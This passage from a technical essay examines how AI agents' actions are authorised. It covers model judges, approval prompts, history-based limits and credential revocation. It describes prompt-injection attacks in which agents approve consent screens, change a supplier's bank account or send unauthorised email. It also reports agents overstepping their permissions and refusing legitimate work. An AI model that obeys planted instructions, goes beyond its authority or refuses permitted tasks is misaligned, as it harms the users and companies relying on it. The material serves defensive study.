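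share of alarms that are false = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + (1 − m)b]

If only one action in 10,000 were a misuse, 98% of alarms would be false. As misuse becomes rarer, each alarm is weaker evidence of misuse, even though the classifier itself hasn't gotten worse.

Anthropic's classifier works in two stages to keep this number down. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer, and a slower stage reasons about whatever the filter blocked. The filter alone misses only 6.6% of the real cases, but it blocks 8.5% of legitimate actions, which would mean about 850 false alarms in the example above.

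Forty false alarms are tolerable if each one causes little disruption. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude gets the reason and usually finds another way to do the task. Claude Code brings in the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This would work less well at a company that sent every alarm to a member of staff, who would soon learn that about five in six were false.

In most of the missed actions that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. In one example, a user had said "Clean up the PR" (a PR is a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier interpreted this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

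OpenAI has a similar judge for its coding agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate its internal use with a sample of 10,000 actions. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside its sandbox, where no review was needed. The judge reviewed the other 720 and refused seven. On artificial test cases, it refused 90.3% of actions that went too far and 99.3% of those caused by three kinds of prompt injection. The prompt injection figure falls to 90.2% when the tests include deletion and tampering, though the team thought many of the extra misses were not serious. They also found ways to mislead the judge and warn against treating it as a guarantee.

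Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives later figures from tests in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the user's environment. The improvement also held on attacks that Apollo had withheld from Anthropic.

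In another test that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts, and none succeeded against three newer Claude models in auto mode. We can learn little about the judge from this, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded when those models ran without it. By contrast, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time without Codex's judge and 5.83% with it. OpenAI has since released a new version.

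### Rules that nobody gave the judge

These error rates depend on the test as well as on the judge. For *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) chose requests that were ambiguous about what the agent was allowed to do. In one, a user asks the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments, without saying whose files. The agent tries to delete a colleague's files, but under the benchmark's answer key it may delete only the user's own.

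The judges in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went too far. They also blocked between 10% and 37% of the permitted ones. In 132 of the 143 cases that went too far, the rule that the agent broke appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool result. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, stating which objects the agent could change, and submitted the same actions again:

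| Product | Forbidden actions approved, without → with the sentence | Permitted actions blocked, without → with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Using a stronger model as the judge did not make up for the missing sentence. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more with a stronger judge. Claude Code missed fewer, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block.

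Extra facts about the objects didn't help on their own either. The fact that a file belongs to a colleague is useful only if the judge is also told that colleagues' files are off limits. Across ten versions of a common judge, the miss rate was 58% with the basic information and 59% when the judge could also read tool results and see who owned each object. When the request stated the rule, the same facts cut misses from 9% to 1%.

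The judge still made some errors even when it had the rule. In one run, Codex's judge rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and it approved 16 of them, usually because the damage looked small or reversible. A company that wants its rules obeyed has to prevent the judge from approving violations because it expects little harm.

The sentences came from the benchmark's answers, so they were complete and correct, which a busy employee's instructions often aren't. The forbidden actions also came from agents trying to help, not from attackers. The extra sentence helped the agents themselves, which proposed no forbidden actions in 384 new runs.

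Many agents have no separate judge, so the agent's own model has to decide whether to obey a request. In *SudoBench*, Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in this role with 135 pairs of requests. The two requests in a pair have the same text, but the agent should carry out one and refuse the other because the user's permissions or the document's author differ. When the models weren't given information about permissions or authorship, they handled both requests correctly in 5.8% of pairs, which reflects only random variation in their answers. That rose to 49% when they had the information.

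Many of the remaining errors were refusals of legitimate work. Even with the information, the models failed to complete 37% of authorised requests, often because the file seemed sensitive. An enforcement point can't fix these errors, because it can block a call but can't make the model attempt one. Blocking every unauthorised call would have raised the score only to 63%.

### How far the argument from context reaches

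Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that missing context is a permanent problem. They start from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that sharing information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, who it is about, what kind it is, and under what conditions it may be shared. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same five questions to an agent's actions.

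The argument has two parts. First, an attacker can answer any of the five questions with a false claim that would make the action appropriate if it were true, such as that the user has already agreed. Second, even a judge that knows the right answers must decide whether the action is justified, and an attacker can influence that decision, for instance by saying that a delay will lose an important client. A judge that can't check such claims must either believe some false ones or reject some true ones.

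They supported this with an experiment on an email assistant whose user had not authorised it to send anything. A second model repeatedly rewrote emails that falsely implied permission. The assistant eventually sent a message in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails.

In that experiment, the assistant that read the emails also judged them. Google's critic and Anthropic's classifier would not have read the false claims, so the attack could not have worked on them in the same way. But they wouldn't read true claims either, so if Northwind emails to say that it really has changed banks, an isolated judge can't use the email to approve the new account. The trade-off therefore remains, because isolating the judge prevents some attacks but also makes it refuse some legitimate work.

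The missing context in Yang and colleagues' tests was less of an obstacle because it was mainly the user's own rules, which an employer can write down without trusting any outsider. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also found that stating a rule helped when one email thread contained both a permitted request and a forbidden one. Without an explicit limit, GPT-5.2 sent the forbidden message in 65% of cases. When the user said that messages to outsiders needed approval, the rate fell to 12%, and for two other models it fell to zero.

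A trusted record can also give a judge missing information, as the purchase order and the supplier register do for the two payment frauds. Outside evidence matters most when the only other evidence comes from the party who benefits. A plumber's one-off bill for an emergency repair may be fair or inflated, and no judge can tell which from the bill alone, so somebody who saw the work has to confirm it.

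### How often people approve

Dana knows things about the company that no model does, which could help in judging whether an action fits the request. But people approve nearly everything that agents ask them to. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August it put the figure at 97%.

An approval rate that high doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of actions if one in a thousand were harmful. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. Partway through a session with a coding agent, the testers saw a clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary one, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in the session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

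Anthropic sells the classifier, and employees may well do better than the testers, who weren't protecting their own files. In Yan's simulated day, people who reviewed every action individually still let through about 40% of the ones that went beyond their request. They did much better than the testers, but they had only 18 everyday actions to judge.

Users gradually stop paying attention to approval prompts, which engineers call approval fatigue, and many escape it by turning the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or exposing files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. For example, approving a routine-looking prompt to run a setup script permits anything the script contains.

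*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or the need to keep working rather than growing trust. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited. It compares a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500, and argues that the second can be less safe despite having more oversight. Its results come from modelling, not tests on people, but Anthropic's figures for long sessions are consistent with them.

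Attackers can also exploit the problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them a harmless-looking summary.

### What Dana would need to see

Suppose the accounts agent asks Dana, "May I pay Northwind's invoice?" Dana will say yes to the diverted payment and to the inflated one, because the question leaves out the only values that are wrong. Asking for the full details helps, but a hijacked agent can write whatever it likes in its own message. The payment service should produce the prompt itself, using the values in the call that it is about to carry out:

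| | This payment | Company records |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | Northwind | Northwind |
| Account | XK-55102 | NW-20417 (supplier register) |
| Sum | £9,400 | £4,200 (purchase order) |

The right-hand column lets Dana catch both frauds. Without it, Dana could catch the first only by knowing Northwind's account number, which few people know, and the second only by knowing roughly what Northwind should charge. The approval must also apply only to these exact values, as a signed mandate does, so that the agent can't change them afterwards.

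If the service can make this comparison, it could refuse any payment that doesn't match, as fixed rules already do without judgement. Dana is more useful when the records may be out of date, as when Northwind says it has changed banks. Dana can then phone Northwind to check, which neither the rule nor a model judge would do.

The company should also ask Dana rarely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes Microsoft's advice that people review only actions that are uncertain or have a large effect. Chrome prompts the user before the agent makes a purchase, sends a message or opens a banking site, and it identifies the most sensitive sites from a fixed list. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show whether an action can be undone, so that people can focus on those that can't. A bank transfer to a stranger can't be undone, unlike saving a draft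 email.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. Some of the plan rejections are probably requests for a better plan, unrelated to safety, but they show that users read a plan before answering.

### When the agent answers the consent screen

All of this assumes that Dana answers the prompt. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, tested what happens when the agent can answer it instead. Many websites show a consent screen before they give another company's software access to an account. The site treats a click on "Approve" as the user's decision because it comes from a browser where the user is logged in. A browser agent works in that browser and can click the button too.

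Hossen built a test website and ran agents on it with two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page, and the page included a short note that presented an access request as a routine step in the work. In the other, the user asked the agent to finish some setup tasks, and the page gave an outside address to receive the account's billing records.

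The agent granted the access or registered the address in all 73 attack runs. It did neither in any of the 92 runs where a harmless note replaced the attacker's. The approval screen's description of the access included the word "privileged".

Hossen then told Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorise an approval and that it should not trust text on pages. The model still approved the request in 7 of 10 runs. With the same instruction, only 1 of 10 attacks had succeeded on an earlier version of the website, but that version used names and labels that hinted at which party was the attacker. Real websites don't provide such hints.

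A check at the website worked better. Before the agent started, the website received a list of the approvals named in the user's task, and it refused all others. The attacks still misled the agents in all 70 runs, but the website refused every request. It also accepted the approval in all 73 runs where the user had asked for it. In another test, the user named one account and the page requested access to a different one. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve the wrong account in all five runs, while GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch in all eight.

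The experiment made the check easier by supplying a correct list. The program that read approvals from the user's request recognised only two forms of wording, and a version for ordinary requests would make mistakes. A real website would also need a way to identify when an agent was using the session. The attack results come from one note per scenario, and rates were lower with other wordings and models.

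Even so, the experiment shows that a click in a logged-in browser is no longer good evidence of a person's consent. If the payment service asks for confirmation in the browser that the accounts agent controls, a hijacked agent can confirm its own payment. The service could send the request to Dana's phone instead, if the agent has no access to the phone. Hossen did not test extra steps like this.

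Even if the question went to Dana's phone, Dana could still approve the attacker's request by relying on the agent's advice. In 49 of the 53 attack runs where the website refused an approval, the agent's final report listed approving it as a next step for the user. A user who followed that report would give the attacker access themselves, which is another reason for the service to send the prompt.

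### Judges alongside other controls

The best argument for a model judge is that it covers actions nobody foresaw. Anthropic describes a case where Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, an employee wanted read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account. The classifier stopped both. A network allowlist might well have permitted the first, and few companies would have a rule for the second.

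Google and Anthropic both combine their judges with other defences. Both companies scan incoming text for planted instructions, and Google's Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use for a task. If a scanner misses 20% of attacks and a judge misses 10%, 2% get past both, provided that their mistakes are unrelated.

Anthropic's experiment with testers suggests that people often don't catch the dangerous commands a classifier misses. The classifier missed 116 of 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of those, or 5%, compared with 13.6% of all the dangerous commands. Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is reasonable if the reviews are rare and deliberate, but the experiment gives little support for also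 asking a person to approve routine actions.

The diverted payment can get past a scanner, a model judge and Dana because none of them has Northwind's real account number. A fourth judge without that number would add very little. If the payment service checks the register before paying, a mistaken approval can still overpay Northwind but can't send the money to a stranger.

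## Limits on sequences of actions, and withdrawing access in time

Suppose the payment service checks every account number against the supplier register, and someone inflates eight Northwind invoices instead of one. The accounts agent then makes eight payments of £9,400. Each is under the £10,000 ceiling and goes to Northwind's real account, but together they total £75,200. The payroll theft also combines steps that look normal individually. The agent reads the payroll file as part of its job and often uploads files to storage, so if the upload tool doesn't report the receiving account, checking each call separately won't stop either step.

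*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a violation as "local" if the call and its arguments reveal it, and "cumulative" if it becomes visible only alongside earlier events. Highlighting the recipient can help a reviewer catch a payment to a forbidden account, but not an eighth payment that is a violation only because of the seven before it.

### Rules that need a memory

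To refuse a cumulative violation, an enforcement point has to store something between calls. For these two cases it needs to know whether the current task has opened the payroll file, and how much the company has recently paid each supplier:

```
Stored for each task:      payroll_read  (starts as "no")
Stored for each supplier:  paid_30_days  (payments in the last 30 days)

when the agent opens the payroll file:
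    set payroll_read to "yes"

before an upload:
    refuse if payroll_read is "yes"

before a payment:
    refuse if paid_30_days + amount > £15,000
    otherwise add the amount to paid_30_days
```

The upload rule stops the theft even if the agent scrambles the file first, because the rule doesn't depend on the file's contents. It also stops the agent from saving a copy of the payroll to the company's own storage, unless staff write an exception.

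If the company has paid Northwind nothing else that month, the payment rule allows the first £9,400 payment and refuses the second, which would bring the total to £18,800. The rule limits the loss but doesn't detect the fraud, so the first inflated payment still goes out. That payment uses up most of the limit, so the rule may refuse an honest bill later in the month.

*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) compares such totals to financial rules against structuring, which is splitting a large transaction into smaller ones to avoid scrutiny. It adds that a system must add up events for the right entity. An attacker who inflated one invoice from each of eight suppliers would never reach a limit set per supplier, so the company also needs a total for the agent.

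A company with many agents needs to track their combined exposure. In an example from *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026), fifty purchasing agents may each place orders of up to $50,000, but the company can tolerate only $250,000 of exposure in a trading day, which six full-sized orders would exceed. When each order was checked separately, the agents overran the limit by a factor of 2.4. They stayed within it when a shared ledger refused any order that would push the total over the limit. The ledger can't rely on the charges that tools declare, because a compromised tool could misreport what kind of order it was placing.

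Shared totals are easy to get wrong when agents work at the same time. Suppose two agents each submit a £9,400 payment to Northwind at once. Both checks read a total of £0, both pass, and £18,800 goes out. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) treats keeping a decision valid until the action takes effect as the main research problem. One solution is to reserve the £9,400 during the first check, so that the second check reads a total that already includes it. Some agent tools already have simpler budgets. Omnigent, for example, can refuse a call or ask for approval based on a user's spending that day.

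Access controls can also use stored history to check one call against the results of an earlier one. *Sapien* (2026) gives the example of the request "refund the person who sent me money last week". Its rule requires the agent to look up the week's transactions first, and then permits a payment only to a sender and for an amount that appeared in them. A list of permitted tools would let the agent send any sum to anyone. Sapien writes the rule from the user's request before the agent reads any outside data. For Dana's request, a similar rule could check the payment against the supplier register and the purchase order, as PAuth does.

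### The Chinese Wall

Rules based on history are much older than AI agents. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalised one that financial firms use for analysts who advise competing companies. A new analyst may open any client's files. After opening Oil Company A's files, the analyst may still open Bank A's, but not Oil Company B's, because the two oil companies compete. If the analyst had opened Oil Company B's files first, Oil Company A's would be off limits instead.

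The system keeps a table with a row for each person and a column for each file, and marks every file that a person has opened. Let x be the group of competitors that a file belongs to, and y the company it concerns. A person may open file r only if every file c that they have already opened satisfies

x(c) ≠ x(r) or y(c) = y(r)

In words, the new file must belong to a different group of competitors or concern the same company.

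The accounts agent's company could put the payroll file and all outside email in one such group:

| What the session has already opened | Next request | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | The payroll file | Allow |
| Northwind's email | The payroll file | Refuse |
| The payroll file | Northwind's email | Refuse |

This rule can distinguish the payroll theft from the month-end read, even though the two calls are identical, because the hijacked agent has already opened an outsider's email. The rule works only if the email group includes everything an outsider can write, such as invoices saved in finance storage. But it also prevents the payroll session from opening a message from an outside pension provider, even when the task requires it.

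Brewer and Nash warn against recording access history separately for each program a person uses, because the person could then open two competitors' files through different programs. A hijacked agent could get around a limit in the same way by having one sub-agent read the email and another open the payroll file, so the history should cover the whole task.

They also add a rule for writing, because without it an analyst could copy Oil Company A's secrets into Bank A's files, where a colleague who advises Oil Company B could read them. Agents can leak information in the same way through a shared folder or memory.

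### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out the limits of rules like these. It considers any monitor that watches a program's steps and stops the program when it is about to break a policy. One example policy bars a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor starts in a "no file read" state and moves to a "file read" state when the program reads a file. In the second state, the monitor stops the program if it tries to send anything.

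Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only policies whose violation shows after a finite number of steps. If s is a complete run of the program and G is the set of acceptable runs, the policy must satisfy

if s ∉ G, then for some step i, no run that begins with the first i steps of s is in G

The condition is that nothing the agent does later can repair a violation. A £15,000 limit on payments meets this condition, because a payment that crosses the limit breaks the rule permanently, but a rule that every supplier must eventually be paid does not, because the agent could still pay later.

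A rule can meet the condition and still be impossible to enforce. For example, a monitor can't enforce a rule that nobody may wait more than a minute for a file, because time keeps passing after the monitor stops the program.

A monitor can therefore limit events, but it can't guarantee that an agent has no bad purpose. Like checks on single calls, it can't distinguish a hijacked agent from an honest one if its records of the two are identical. Recording more events makes identical records rarer, but a single inflated payment can still follow the same events as an honest one.

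Schneider also showed that no monitor of this kind can enforce exactly the rule that secrets must not leak, because whether one run leaks a secret depends partly on what the program would have done in other runs. A monitor can only enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on every upload after the payroll read, which also blocks harmless uploads. To prevent leaks, the ban must also cover every other way the accounts agent can send data, including emails, public links and the reference text on a payment.

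### Combined information

Surapani and colleagues judge limits on combined effects to be the least satisfied of their seven requirements for agent authorisation. They compared ten families of mechanism and found that eight did nothing to meet this requirement. The other two, information flow control and signed records of where data came from, met it only partly. None of the ten limited an agent's total use of information based on its task.

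The main concern is combinations of facts, more than sums of money. An assistant with permission to read someone's calendar, location, email and contacts can work out a relationship that no single source reveals. Payroll figures can have the same problem. Suppose the accounts agent is allowed to tell managers the total payroll each month, and reports £412,000 for March and £408,500 for April. Anyone who knows that the only change was one person leaving can work out that the person earned £3,500 a month.

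A ledger works for payments because sums of money can be added, but there is no comparable unit for what someone can infer. Labels can record that a summary drew on the payroll file, but not how much of the file the summary reveals. Surapani and colleagues therefore consider this requirement the hardest of the seven to define formally. *The Irreversibility Budget* (September 2026) addresses the easier part of the gap, the effects that a system can assign numbers to and add up.

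### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a simpler rule that needs no running totals. Until there is a reliable way to detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes input that an attacker could have written.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

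If a task requires all three, a person or another reliable check should supervise the agent.

Meta's reasoning is that the most damaging attacks need an agent that reads untrusted content, has access to private data and can communicate externally. In its example, a spam email tells an assistant to collect the user's private messages and send them to the attacker. The attack fails if the assistant reads email only from trusted senders, has no access to real private data, or needs a person's approval to write to strangers. An agent's permissions can also change during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

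The rule restricts useful agents. To pay Northwind, the accounts agent has to read an outsider's invoice, reach the company's bank account and move money, so Dana would have to approve every payment. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't fit some highly sought-after uses well, such as background work that would be disrupted by stopping for approval. It also warns that the protection fails if users approve requests blindly.

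Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, called Meta's rule the best practical advice available while developers lack reliable defences. Willison's earlier warning, the "lethal trifecta", covered only the theft of private data, while Meta's rule also covers harmful changes. Willison later objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things as "safe". An agent that runs a company's public noticeboard, for example, could be tricked into posting a false product recall without seeing any private data. Meta's team accepted the objection, relabelled the diagram and described the rule as a minimum bar.

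A team of agents can also break the rule even when each agent obeys it. For *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) built an accounts team of five agents on seL4, a small operating system kernel with mathematically proven security properties. One agent could read suppliers' emails but had no access to company records or the bank. It passed text to an invoice agent, which passed text to a coordinator that could change suppliers' bank details.

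Alhindi sent the team a genuine invoice with a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's account. The note reached the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs, and the coordinator changed the account in 7. The attacker received no money during the test, because the team had already approved each invoice with the old account, but the next payment would have gone to the new one.

Alhindi then replaced the email agent with an ordinary program that extracted only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, the note reached no agent. The test used one small model and one malicious email, so the rates could differ with other models or emails. The fix works only when a team doesn't need the full text of an email.

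A company can look for such paths before it turns the agents on. Alhindi's method traces where each agent can pass text, including through shared records. It flags any agent that can change something if both outside text and private data can reach it. The method works only if the connections between the agents are fixed in advance.

### Spotting unusual behaviour

A company can also have a program learn how an agent normally behaves and flag anything unusual, such as a new sequence of calls, an odd value or a file the agent rarely opens. This can catch an inflated payment even when there is no purchase order. Suppose Northwind's bills average £4,200, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much they usually vary) of £300. A bill for £9,400 is then

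(9,400 − 4,200) / 300 ≈ 17

standard deviations above the average, and almost any monitor would flag it. But if a builder's bills have the same average and a standard deviation of £4,000, the same sum is only 1.3 standard deviations above it. A new supplier has no history to compare with.

Even when it hasn't been hijacked, an agent may handle the same request with different calls from one day to the next. A monitor strict enough to flag much of this variation would raise mostly false alarms, as with the classifier in the previous section, while a looser one would miss more attacks. An attacker can also make changes gradually. If Northwind's bills rose by 5% a month from £4,200, they would pass £9,400 after 17 months, and a monitor that kept learning from recent bills might never flag the increase.

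Surapani and colleagues recommend using a risk score to decide when an otherwise permitted action needs extra approval, and keeping fixed rules for actions the company never allows. An alarm raised after a bank transfer may come too late to recover the money, but the company can still respond by withdrawing the agent's access.

### Stopping an agent partway through a task

An agent that makes one call every two seconds can make 1,800 calls with a credential that lasts an hour. If the company can't cancel the credential early, an attacker who hijacks the agent at the start of that hour can use all of them. If it can, then

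calls after the hijack = (time to notice + time for the cancellation to spread) / time between calls

If a hijacked agent makes one call every two seconds, staff notice after five minutes, and cancelling its access takes another 30 seconds to reach every service, the attacker gets 165 calls. Faster cancellation could prevent at most 15 of these, so the company would gain more by noticing sooner.

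A cancellation may not reach every service. Many services check only a credential's signature and expiry time, so they keep accepting a cancelled credential until it expires. Each enforcement point therefore needs to check a current list of cancelled credentials, or send every call through a central broker that does. If a service fetches the list only once a minute to save time, a hijacked agent can make up to 30 more calls there.

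The agent may also have passed narrower credentials to sub-agents, and cancelling its own doesn't necessarily cancel theirs. Macaroons make it easier to cancel them all, because every narrowed copy carries the original's identifier and the issuing service can reject every credential with that identifier at once. Surapani and colleagues found that cancellation doesn't propagate between companies. They also consider it an unresolved problem how to cancel sub-agents' access, pending calls and cached data when something goes wrong during a task.

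Permission can also become outdated without an attack. If Dana cancels the Northwind payment, the agent's credential may remain valid for the rest of the hour. Surapani and colleagues propose a test in which a user gives an agent an hour to query a database, then cancels the task after 45 minutes. The system should allow queries made before the cancellation and refuse one at minute 50, even if the agent has saved a copy of its credential. It must also handle any query still running when the user cancels.

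Cancelling an agent's credentials doesn't stop it from running. In Alhindi's system, a separate supervisor can stop one agent while the others continue. The coordinator can ask the supervisor to stop an agent. This is risky because planted text reached the coordinator in more than half the runs, and an attacker who controlled the coordinator could shut down the other agents. Giving that power to staff and to a monitoring program that reads no outside text instead would be safer.

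An approved payment may wait in a queue before the bank sends it, so the payment service should check that the agent's access is valid when the agent submits the request and again immediately before releasing the money.
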